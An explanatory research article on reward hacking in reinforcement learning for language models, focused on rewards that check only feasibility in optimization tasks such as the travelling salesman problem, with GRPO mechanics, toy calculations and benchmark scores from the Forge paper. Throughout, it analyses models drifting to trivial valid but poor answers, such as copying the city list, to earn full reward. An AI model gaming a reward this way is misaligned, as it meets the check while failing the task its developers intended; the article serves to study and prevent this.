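# Reward hacking when the reward checks only feasibility: early shortcuts in reinforcement learning for language models, their detection and better rewards

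## Feasible answers, good answers and how training rewards them

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. On some problems, a program can do the scoring. In optimization problems, such as planning a delivery route, an answer can be valid but still poor. If the program scores only validity, a model can earn full marks with poor answers. Researchers treat this as a form of reward hacking, and Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Forge* that it tends to begin early in training.

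The travelling salesman problem is the standard example. Given a list of cities and the distance between each pair, the task is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. In a fictional case with five cities, listed as A, B, C, D and E, the cities form two groups. A, C and E are 2 km from one another, and B and D are 2 km from each other. Trips between the groups are 20 km, except A–B and D–E, which are 19 km. Copying out the list and returning to A gives the tour A–B–C–D–E–A, which crosses between the groups four times and measures 19 + 20 + 20 + 19 + 2 = 80 km. The tour A–C–E–D–B–A crosses twice and measures 2 + 2 + 19 + 2 + 19 = 44 km.

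A constraint is a condition that an answer must meet to count, such as visiting each city exactly once. A feasible answer satisfies every stated constraint, whatever its quality. The objective is the number that measures how good a feasible answer is, such as the length of a tour. Both tours above are feasible, and the 80 km one is also a trivial feasible answer, meaning it can be written down with almost no search.

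Other problems also have trivial feasible answers. In graph colouring, the goal is to use as few colours as possible without giving two linked points the same one, and giving every point its own colour is always allowed. In the knapsack problem, the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, and a single light item is a feasible answer. Feasible answers are harder to find in subset sum, because the chosen numbers must add up to exactly the target. All of these problems are among the ten tasks on which Li and colleagues train their model.

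A feasibility-only reward is the same for every feasible answer, so the 80 km tour and the 44 km tour both receive 1. A quality-aware reward rises as the objective of a feasible answer improves, so the 44 km tour receives more.

### Checking a tour and finding the best one

A verifier is a program that checks an answer, and the reward depends on its result. For a tour, it checks that the route visits each city once and ends where it began, then adds up the distances. A tour of fifty cities has fifty distances to add, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of cities.

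Finding the shortest tour is harder. Five cities allow only 12 different tours, ignoring the starting point and direction of travel, and checking all 12 by hand shows that the shortest is 44 km. For *n* cities there are (*n* − 1)!/2 tours, which is roughly 3 × 10<sup>62</sup> for 50 cities, about the size of the test problems that Li and colleagues use. Good algorithms avoid checking every tour, but no known algorithm always finds the shortest in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

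Computer scientists call such a problem NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed "yes" quickly, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. Whether fast methods exist is still an open question. One popular reason to doubt that they do was the exponential time hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time and on which many other hardness results rested. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and the Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the background. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory, so the refutation makes no difference to route planning.

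A verifier can quickly measure the 44 km tour but cannot quickly confirm that it is the shortest. Rewarding quality therefore requires an answer to compare against, usually from a heuristic solver, a program that finds good answers quickly but doesn't guarantee that they are the best. Li and colleagues' solver for tours starts from several cities in turn, always travels to the nearest unvisited city, and then repeatedly swaps pairs of links wherever a swap shortens the route. On the five cities, the nearest-city rule alone happens to give the 44 km tour when it starts from A and breaks ties alphabetically. Much of the appeal of a feasibility-only reward is that it needs no solver.

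### From a verdict to a change in the model

Before developers used programs to score answers, they usually used a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human judgements which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open language models, replaced the reward model with a verification function and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

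Rewards computed by a program are attractive partly because a program seems harder to fool. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the first reasoning model learned mathematics, code and logic from rule-based rewards alone. It received one reward for a correct final answer or for code that passed its tests, and another for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen that they are open to reward hacking in large-scale training. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that verifiable signals have their own weakness because they are narrow. A program that checks only the final answer gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess the same score, and one that checks only whether a tour is valid ignores its length.

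Li and colleagues, like DeepSeek-AI, trained mainly with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

1. Take one prompt and sample a group of *G* answers from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16.
2. Score each answer. This gives the rewards *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>G</sub>.
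3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. Adjust the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage less so. Every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer carries the same advantage.

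Two mechanisms keep the last step small. The algorithm stops rewarding an increase or decrease in an answer's probability once the change passes a set ratio, and a penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains an extra network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory and computation that network would need.

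Suppose the model gives four answers to the five-city problem: the 44 km tour, the 80 km tour, a route that leaves out D and a route that visits B twice. A feasibility-only reward scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update reinforces the 80 km tour with the same weight as the 44 km tour.

If only the 80 km tour had been valid, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.43, and the advantage of that poor tour would rise to about +1.73. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of enlarging the advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. When a model rarely produces a valid tour, the first few valid ones therefore get larger advantages,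 whatever their length.

If all four answers earn the same reward, every numerator is zero, and so is the standard deviation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a version of GRPO with a small constant that stabilizes the division, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt.

### Counting valid answers and weighing them

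Li and colleagues test their models with two numbers. The success rate (SR) is the share of test problems on which the model gives a feasible answer. The quality ratio (QR) compares the answer with the heuristic solver's. Where smaller is better, as with tours, it is the solver's value divided by the model's, and where larger is better it is the reverse. An infeasible answer counts as 0, and the average runs over all problems. The 80 km tour, against a solver's 44 km, has a ratio of 44/80 = 0.55. (Some papers write AR for this measure, and so does the appendix of *Forge* in places.)

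QR combines how often the model's answers are valid with how good the valid ones are. Dividing QR by SR gives the quality among feasible answers alone. For example, on a test of ten problems, one model might give eight valid answers, four with a ratio of 0.4 and four with a ratio of 0.6. Its SR is 80%, its QR is (4 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6)/10 = 40%, and its quality among feasible answers is 50%. A second model gives only five valid answers, each with a ratio of 0.8. Its SR is 50% and its QR is also 40%, but its quality among feasible answers is 80%. If the first model learned to answer the other two problems with tours of its usual quality, its QR would rise to 50% although its tours had not improved.

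The solver's answer is a baseline for comparison and is not necessarily optimal. On meeting scheduling, Li and colleagues report an SR of 97.0% and a QR of 97.5% for the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is possible only if some of its schedules are better than the solver's.

### Whether this is reward hacking

In the broad sense, reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving, or while harming, what the reward was meant to stand for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. They set a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, against a proxy, which stands in for it during training. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In symbols, there are two policies π and π′ such that

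$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where *J* is the reward that a policy can expect to earn.

One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose proxy reward gives 1 point for each room cleaned. The owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3. Because the proxy weights all rooms equally, it ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom (2 points) above cleaning only the kitchen (1 point), while the owner would rather have the kitchen clean (3 against 2.5).

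A feasibility-only reward for tours creates the same conflict, though less obviously. For single answers, it never scores a worse tour above a better one, though it may score them equally. The conflict appears when a policy sometimes gives invalid routes. Suppose one policy gives the 44 km tour 60% of the time and an invalid route otherwise. Its expected feasibility reward and expected quality are both 0.6, with invalid routes counted as 0. A second policy always copies out the list, which earns a feasibility reward of 1.0 but has a quality of 0.55. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the feasibility-only reward is hackable.

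That verdict is weak because nearly every practical reward is hackable under this definition. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies alike. The definition also requires only that a harmful change exists, not that training will find it. And it misses a case that matters here. If a model already gives valid tours every time and its tours lengthen from 44 km to 80 km, the proxy stays at 1.0. Because the proxy has not risen, the change falls outside the formal definition, although an ordinary observer would say that the reward had failed.

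The model produces valid tours, exactly as the reward specifies, without editing any test file or finding a bug in the checking program. Some researchers would therefore call this a badly specified reward and keep "hacking" for exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) leans towards this usage. It uses "specification gaming" for the general failure, in which a system satisfies an objective as written but misses its intent, and associates "reward hacking" with exploiting the reward signal or the evaluation machinery.

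Others use the term more widely. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) counts as reward hacking both satisfying a flawed reward as written and exploiting bugs in the training environment, and calls the boundary between them "necessarily fuzzy". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, also includes neglect of unmeasured quality, which fits the 80 km tour well, but warns against combining it with the other mechanisms into a single rate. This warning is sound, because knowing how often coding models rewrite their tests is of very little use in estimating how often a route planner just keeps the order in the list.

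### The claim in *Forge*

In discussing an experiment that compares rewards, Li and colleagues write that schemes that "focus solely on feasibility" and give a fixed reward of 1.0 for it "tend to induce reward hacking in the early training stage". Their reason is that "finding a feasible solution is relatively easy for LLMs" (large language models).

The claim is a single sentence that doesn't describe the hacked answers or give a step number for "early". Reading the hacked answers as trivial feasible ones is natural, but the sentence doesn't confirm it. "Relatively easy" presumably means easier than finding a good solution. That is hard to dispute for the travelling salesman problem, where the list of cities is itself an answer. But the claim covers feasible solutions in general, and for some of the ten tasks, such as subset sum, finding a valid answer takes real work. Feasible solutions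 also have to be easy for the model to find early in training. A model that learned to produce valid answers only after long practice could still keep giving poor ones, but early ease would not be the reason.

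## Theory: why a flat reward favours the easiest valid answer

A feasibility-only reward is flat, meaning that every valid tour gets a reward of 1, whatever its length. One standard result predicts that training on such a reward will make a model's tours valid more often without changing their quality. Other results predict a drift towards whichever valid answer the model can produce most easily. The predictions differ because they rest on different assumptions about what a model can learn and how training samples its answers. The toy calculations below, which use made-up numbers and don't come from any paper, show the direction and rough size of each effect.

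### Reliable methods earn more

Suppose a model can answer a tour problem in two ways. It can search by comparing routes, which gives a valid tour 60% of the time, with an average quality of 0.8 when valid. Or it can copy out the list of cities, which gives a valid tour 99% of the time, with a quality of 0.3 when valid. The expected flat reward is the chance of a valid answer, so it is 0.60 for searching and 0.99 for copying. If invalid answers count as 0, the average true quality is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for searching and 0.99 × 0.3 ≈ 0.30 for copying. The flat reward is hackable for the same reason as in the five-city example, because it favours copying even though searching has the higher average quality.

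The 60% success rate is plausible. If a search takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 95% of the time, the whole search succeeds about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, which is still less often than copying does.

Skalse and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which the true reward is a bell curve over positions and the proxy replaces the curve with a step function. An agent that moves to one of two other positions with equal chance can get a higher true reward but a lower proxy reward, on average, than an agent that stays where it is. Careful search is a similar gamble because it sometimes fails outright, and a flat reward gives it no extra credit for finding a better tour when it succeeds.

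Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out how training acts on such a choice. They treat reasoning as a series of choices among skills that the model already has, with a verifier that checks only the final output. For each choice they define a task-advantage ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{valid} \mid \text{the model makes this choice})}{P(\text{valid} \mid \text{it does not})}$$

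They prove that the expected update makes a choice more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. In the toy example, ρ is 0.99/0.60 = 1.65 for copying and 0.60/0.99 = 0.61 for searching. Training therefore makes searching less likely, although most searches succeed.

The same ratio applies to smaller decisions. Suppose a model has already written a valid tour and can either stop or swap two links to shorten it. The swap cannot make the tour any more valid, and it has some chance of making it invalid, say 2%, so its ratio is 0.98. A flat reward therefore slightly discourages the swap, even though it would improve the tour.

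Small preferences compound over training. Barzilai and colleagues analyse training on successful answers only. In an extreme version of this training, the model would use each method exactly as often as it appeared among the previous round's valid answers. The odds of copying would then be multiplied by 1.65 each round. A model that starts by copying 10% of the time would copy 58% of the time after five rounds and 94% after ten. Over the ten rounds, its success rate would rise from 64% to 97%, while the quality of its valid answers would drop from 0.72 to 0.32.

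This calculation holds the two methods fixed. In real training, the model might get better at searching, but it also gets less practice as it searches less.

A quality-aware reward would give 0.48 for searching and 0.30 for copying, which reverses the preference. But searching must produce a valid answer more than 37% of the time to score higher on average, and a penalty for invalid answers raises that threshold. A weak model may therefore favour easy answers at first even with a much better reward.

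### Common answers pull ahead of rare ones

A model's starting habits matter even when two answers are equally reliable. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a very simple case, a softmax policy that picks one answer from a fixed set. Such a policy keeps a score for each answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward *V*, the score of an answer with probability *p* and reward *r* changes at the rate *p*(*r* − *V*). The ratio between two answers' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, so

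$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = p_A(r_A - V) - p_B(r_B - V).$$

The formula multiplies each answer's advantage by how often the model already gives that answer. In the toy cases below, A is the copied list, B is a better tour, and all other answers are invalid and earn 0. A positive rate means A gains on B.

| Reward | Share of A | Share of B | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average reward *V* | Rate |
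|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.30 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | +0.136 |
| Quality-aware | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.154 | −0.008 |
| Quality-aware | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.13 | +0.018 |
| Quality-aware | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.301 | −0.011 |

Under the flat reward, the copied list becomes more likely, although the better tour is just as valid. Rewarding quality is just enough to favour the better tour when it starts at 8%, but not when it starts at 5%.

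Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximizing average reward makes collapse onto a few answers inevitable, and that an early lead reinforces itself. With unequal rewards, however, the lead can start to shrink, as the last row shows. Once the model copies the list 95% of the time, the average reward is about 0.3, copying no longer beats the average, and the better tour starts to gain. This reversal cannot happen with a flat reward, because the rate simplifies to (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)(1 − *V*), which is positive whenever A is more common than B and some answers are still invalid.

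The exact gradient also gives some weight to every answer, whereas GRPO learns only from the answers it samples. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that an answer much rarer than one in *K*, where *K* is the group size, usually goes unsampled and loses probability as the sampled valid answers gain it. In groups of 16, an answer with a 1% probability appears in about 15% of groups, and one with a 0.1% probability in fewer than 2%. The paper calls the loss irreversible. That seems too strong for a language model, which trains on many prompts and can relearn from one prompt what it lost on another, but recovery would be slow.

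They also ran GRPO on a small artificial policy with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability. The policy concentrated on the correct output that was most probable at the start. When all outputs started with equal probability, the one that came to dominate depended on chance.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive equations for GRPO that resemble those for natural selection between competing types. A type of valid answer grows only if its share of the valid answers is larger than the sum of all the types' squared shares. If three types make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the valid answers, that sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the first type grows and the other two shrink. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that the correct answers the base model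 already favoured are more likely to gain probability and also gain more of it.

A language model's answer to a fifty-city problem includes its reasoning and almost never recurs word for word, but repetition can still matter because different answers can use the same strategy. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) make this argument in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They count two answers as the same strategy if an update that reinforces one also reinforces the other, and if updates on further answers affect both in similar ways. To test whether these groups mean anything to a human reader, they had another model sort correct solutions to maths problems from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct by solution method. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different methods, which had weak or even opposing effects on each other.

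Reinforcing one copied list probably makes other copied lists more likely. This effect may be stronger for copying than for most strategies, because copying works the same way for any list of cities, so practice on one prompt should carry over to the next.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*, describe the same problem within a single group of samples and call it frequency dominance. Their models write programs for optimization contests, where a group often contains one strong program and many small variations on a common, weaker one. The weaker programs together carry more weight in the update than the strong one whenever *nĀ*<sub>y</sub> > *Â*<sub>x</sub>, where *n* is the number of weaker programs, *Ā*<sub>y</sub> is their average advantage and *Â*<sub>x</sub> is the strong program's advantage.

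For instance, a group of 16 answers might contain one tour of quality 0.9, nine of quality 0.5 and six invalid answers. If the reward equals the quality, the mean is about 0.34. The best tour is 0.56 above the mean and each of the nine mediocre tours is 0.16 above it, so the nine together have 2.6 times the weight of the best one. A flat reward gives all ten valid tours the same advantage, so the nine together have nine times its weight. Grading the answers reduces the imbalance but does not remove it, so Lin and colleagues' own method, RiVER, ranks the answers and gives the best one a separate bonus.

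### When every answer in a group is valid

A group whose answers all earn the same reward gives GRPO no learning signal. Under a flat reward, this includes every group in which all the answers are valid. With 16 independent answers, each with a 95% chance of being valid, all 16 are valid in 0.95<sup>16</sup> ≈ 44% of groups. If the chance is 99%, all 16 are valid in 85% of groups.

The remaining groups still provide a signal only about validity. In a group with fifteen valid answers and one invalid one, the invalid answer has an advantage of about −3.87 and each valid answer has about +0.26. The update therefore pushes strongly against the invalid answer and favours all fifteen valid tours equally, whatever their length. Since careful search causes more of the invalid answers in the toy example, even this late signal discourages careful search.

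Lin and colleagues have a general way to measure how much a verifier can tell a group's answers apart. Let *p*<sub>z</sub> be the probability that an answer to a given prompt receives the feedback value *z*. For a group of *G* answers, they define the feedback resolution as

$$\mathrm{GFR}_G = -\frac{1}{G-1}\log\sum_z p_z^{\,G}.$$

The probability that the whole group receives identical feedback, which they call a collision, is then

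$$P(Z_1 = \dots = Z_G) = e^{-(G-1)\,\mathrm{GFR}_G} = \sum_z p_z^{\,G}.$$

A flat reward gives only two feedback values, valid and invalid. At 95% validity, the sum is 0.95<sup>16</sup> + 0.05<sup>16</sup>, which gives the same 44% and a resolution of only 0.055. The formula is symmetric, so a model whose answers are valid only 5% of the time also learns nothing from 44% of its groups, because every answer in them fails. If the verifier instead sorted valid answers into five equally common grades of quality, the chance of a collision at 95% validity would be less than one in a billion.

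However, finer grades help only if the answers differ. Once a model copies the list in 99% of its answers, 85% of groups contain sixteen identical tours, which no reward based on the tour alone can rank. Switching from a flat reward to a quality-aware one late in training may therefore achieve much less than using the quality-aware reward from the start.

Rad and colleagues have a more hopeful result about imperfect verifiers, though it gives little comfort here. They define *J* as the rate at which a verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. As long as *J* stays above zero, the verifier's errors slow learning but do not change what the model finally learns. We can treat a flat reward as a faulty test for good tours. It accepts every good tour, and if half of the other answers are invalid, it wrongly accepts the remaining half. *J* is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5,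 so by this result the model should eventually learn to produce good tours.

But their model assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted, while a feasibility check always accepts a correctly copied list. As the language model stops giving invalid answers, nearly all its wrong answers are valid but poor tours. The rate of false acceptance then approaches 1 and *J* approaches zero, where their equations predict no systematic improvement.

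### The KL penalty and the mix of valid answers

The result that predicts no loss of quality comes from the penalty that keeps a model close to its reference copy. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the policy could be any distribution at all, the one with the best balance of reward and penalty would be

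$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference policy. Under a flat reward, the exponential factor is the same for every valid answer to a prompt. The valid answers therefore gain at the expense of the invalid ones but keep their proportions among themselves.

Suppose the reference model copies the list 20% of the time, gives a good tour 5% of the time and gives an invalid answer otherwise. With β = 0.5, the optimum is 57% copied lists, 14% good tours and 29% invalid answers. As β shrinks towards zero, it approaches 80% copied lists and 20% good tours. The ratio of copied lists to good tours stays at four to one. If a copied list has quality 0.3 and a good tour has quality 0.8, the quality among feasible answers stays at 0.40, while the quality ratio over all answers rises from 0.10 in the reference model to 0.40 in the limit. On this theory,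 a flat reward improves the model overall without lowering the quality of its valid answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls the limiting distribution the filtered model, because it is what remains after discarding the reference model's invalid answers.

Any fall in quality must therefore come from something the formula leaves out. One possible cause is that the model cannot tell in advance which of its attempts will succeed. The formula keeps successful searches and removes failed ones, but a model that can only decide whether to search must keep or drop both together, so the difference in reliability matters again. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for strategies. If the gap in reward between the best strategy and the next is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one, despite the penalty.

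In the earlier toy example the gap is 0.99 − 0.60 = 0.39. With β = 0.1, a reference model that copies 10% of the time becomes an optimal policy that copies 85% of the time. *Forge* used a coefficient of just 0.001. If this coefficient is β, the penalty would do almost nothing to preserve the mix. In the four-to-one example, always copying the list adds only 0.22 units of divergence compared with keeping the mix, so an advantage of about 0.02 percentage points in validity would offset the added penalty.

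Dymetman's own explanation is that the model class is limited. A language model can reliably produce one valid answer by learning to make each token of that answer likely in turn. Matching the filtered model is harder because the language model has to balance the probabilities at every point where valid answers diverge, and Dymetman cites cases where models of this kind provably cannot do so.

In a small example of this result, a model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Each choice depends only on the token before it, so the model cannot use the first token when it writes the last. The easiest way to produce a valid sequence is therefore to repeat the same token. At β = 0.2, the optimized model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would put about 49% on the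 six valid sequences whose middle token differs from the other two.

The pressure for validity at low β drove the collapse, not the limits of the model class. By optimizing for closeness to the filtered model, Dymetman found another policy in the same class that came almost twice as close to it as the collapsed policy did. Dymetman presents the wider argument about language models as a qualitative prediction, without a formal guarantee.

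Neither this example nor Lochab and colleagues' experiment assigns different qualities to the valid answers, so they show concentration but not a decline in quality. Concentration lowers quality only if the answer that takes over is worse than the average valid answer. In the four-to-one mix, always copying the list would lower the quality from 0.40 to 0.30, but always giving the good tour would raise it to 0.80. A model that usually travels to the nearest unvisited city could collapse onto fairly good tours. Predicting a decline therefore requires the empirical assumption that the easiest valid answers are also poor. This is plausible for copied lists and for colourings that give every point its own colour, but needs checking in other cases.

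Average quality can also fall when the quality of the model's valid answers to each problem stays the same. Suppose a test has two problems. On the easier one, 90% of the model's answers are valid, with an average quality of 0.8. On the harder one, 10% are valid, with an average quality of 0.3. The average quality of all valid answers is 0.75. If training makes every answer valid without changing the quality on either problem, the average drops to 0.55, because the harder problem now contributes half of the valid answers. A lower ratio of QR to SR is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking unless quality is compared problem by problem.

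### Starting from a weak model

The reliability argument assumes that copying is the more reliable method. But Barzilai and colleagues prove that training can settle on a worse method even when a perfectly reliable one is available, if the model starts out too weak to benefit from it.

In their example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the model then writes two more tokens, each 1 or 2. The verifier accepts an answer of 1, 1 to either prompt, but accepts 2, 2 only when the prompt is 1. Always writing 1 therefore succeeds every time, and always writing 2 succeeds half the time. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the chance that the untrained model writes 1 at each step. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds when it also writes 1 second, which has probability *p*<sub>0</sub>. If it writes 2 first, it needs another 2 and the right prompt, which has probability (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/2. The first token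 1 is the better choice only if

$$p_0 > \frac{1 - p_0}{2}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p_0 > \frac{1}{3}.$$

Barzilai and colleagues show that this initial comparison decides the outcome. In the limit of very large batches, a model that starts above one third ends with a success rate of 1, and a model that starts below it ends at 1/2. The second model can write 1, 1, which earns a perfect reward, but training moves it away from that answer because a correct first step seldom leads to that reward when the second step is usually wrong.

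The proof covers training without a KL penalty, on successful answers only, and shows how a model can get stuck at low validity. It does not directly address valid answers of low quality. But careful search has the same weakness, since its first steps lead to reward only if the model can complete the later ones. Under a flat reward, a weak model could abandon search even if, with enough practice, its searches would have become as reliable as copying. A model that copies lists already gets 99% of the reward, compared with half for the stuck model in the proof, so its training curve would look like a success.

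### What this predicts about timing

Li and colleagues report that the reward hacking happens early in training, and the theory mostly supports this, under certain conditions. While many answers are still invalid, most of the signal concerns feasibility, even under a quality-aware reward. Suppose 30% of answers are valid, and the valid ones have an average quality of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the reward equals quality, the difference between valid and invalid answers accounts for 83% of the variation in reward. At 95% validity it accounts for only 26%, so most of the signal then concerns quality. Under a flat reward, it accounts for all the variation at every stage, and that variation shrinks as validity approaches 100%.

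The equations of Rad and colleagues give rough estimates of how fast a model changes during training. With an accurate verifier, the share of valid answers grows fastest when half the answers are valid. Growth per step falls to about 8% of its peak when 95% are valid, and to under 1% when 99% are. Competition among valid answers slows less, to 44% and 20% of its peak rate at those same levels. A model could therefore keep narrowing its range of answers for some time after its success rate seems to have levelled off.

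Evidence from other tasks is consistent with an early start. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that, from the first pass through the training data, most updates go to problems the model has already solved at least once. With eight samples per problem, one success implies that the model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Most updates therefore shift probability among solutions the model can already produce.

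Once nearly all answers are valid, training does little to undo the habit. When all answers in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero. Groups with mixed rewards still favour the more reliable method, and the better tours may have become too rare to sample. The KL penalty still pulls the model towards its reference copy, but only weakly if the coefficient is as small as 0.001.

How early the shift comes should depend on how often the model's answers are valid at the start. A model whose tours are already 95% valid gets little signal from a flat reward, so if those tours are poor, the model probably had the habit before reinforcement learning began. A model that is valid only 1% of the time learns nothing from 85% of its groups of 16, so on a task like subset sum the shift might come late or not at all. For models between these extremes, the theory predicts that on a fixed set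 of problems the success rate will climb while the quality of feasible answers falls, and then both will flatten out. If quality is low from the first step and stays there, the flat reward has neither improved nor worsened it.

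## Benchmark measurements: how easy feasibility is for language models

Li and colleagues argue that early reward hacking happens because language models find feasible solutions relatively easily. "Easily" could mean that a trivial feasible answer exists, that a model gives feasible answers before any training on the task, or that training quickly teaches it to do so. The distinction matters because a trivial answer can be an early shortcut only if the model gives it.

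### Trivial answers in the ten tasks

Eight of the ten tasks in *Forge* have a trivial feasible answer. The quality figures below are rough estimates based on the sizes of the test problems. A quality of 1 would match the heuristic solver. A vertex is a point in a network.

| Task | Trivial feasible answer | Rough quality |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum independent set (the most vertices with no links between them) | One vertex | 0.05–0.06 |
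| Maximum clique (the most vertices that all link to one another) | One vertex | 0.13–0.25 |
| Graph colouring | A separate colour for every vertex | 0.15–0.25 |
| Set cover (the fewest subsets that together contain every element) | All the subsets | 0.2, if 5 of 25 subsets would do |
| Knapsack | Any six items | 0.2 |
| Meeting scheduling (the highest total attendance) | One meeting | 0.1 |
| Balanced bisection (two equal halves with the least link weight between them) | The first half of the list and the second half | Depends on the network |
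| Travelling salesman | The cities in the order listed | Depends on the distances |
| Subset sum (the most numbers that add up to a target) | None | – |
| Hamiltonian cycle (a round trip along existing links) | None, if the trip must visit every vertex | – |

Meeting scheduling is a borderline case, since even one meeting needs a large enough room and a time when everyone is free. In the knapsack problems, no item weighs more than 200 units and the capacity is at least 1,275, so any six items fit.

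Subset sum has many valid answers. With 17 numbers between 1 and 15, several hundred subsets typically add up to the target, but a model can't simply copy one out and has to do the arithmetic to find it.

The description of the Hamiltonian cycle task is ambiguous. It defines the cycle as one that visits every vertex, but it also sets the goal of including as many vertices as possible, which makes sense only if shorter cycles count. If they do, three vertices that all link to one another are enough. If only full cycles count, copying the list of vertices almost never works, because about half of all pairs are linked in the test networks and a fixed order of 45 vertices would form a cycle about once in 35 trillion attempts. In the travelling salesman problem, a copied list is always feasible because every pair of cities has a distance.

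### Scores before training on the tasks

Li and colleagues test models on FORGE-Bench, a set of 1,000 problems, 100 per task. The table shows SR and QR, in percent, for some of the models that had no training on these tasks. "Graph" covers cliques, independent sets and colouring; "Selection" covers subset sum, set cover and knapsack; and "Planning" covers tours and Hamiltonian cycles.

| Task group | o3 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-7B |
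|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 97.0 / 86.4 | 86.0 / 78.2 | 64.7 / 29.3 | 35.3 / 15.2 | 11.0 / 3.1 |
| Scheduling | 99.0 / 94.5 | 99.0 / 91.4 | 79.0 / 59.8 | 15.0 / 12.8 | 40.0 / 19.8 |
| Bisection | 100.0 / 51.4 | 98.0 / 77.1 | 100.0 / 53.0 | 100.0 / 51.7 | 67.0 / 34.0 |
| Selection | 87.4 / 87.3 | 99.3 / 98.5 | 14.7 / 9.3 | 32.0 / 22.4 | 26.7 / 15.2 |
| Planning | 74.0 / 65.1 | 61.9 / 54.3 | 52.0 / 29.6 | 23.5 / 6.7 | 3.5 / 1.0 |
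| Overall | 91.5 / 76.9 | 88.8 / 79.9 | 62.1 / 36.2 | 41.2 / 21.8 | 29.6 / 14.6 |

GPT-4o has an SR of 62.1% and a QR of 36.2%. The abstract of *Forge* mistakenly gives it 29.6% and 14.6%, which are the figures for Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Li and colleagues later trained.

The overall scores are plain averages of the five groups, so bisection, a single task, counts as much as the three graph tasks together. If every task counted equally, Qwen2.5-7B's SR would be 22.7% and GPT-4o's would be 52.1%.

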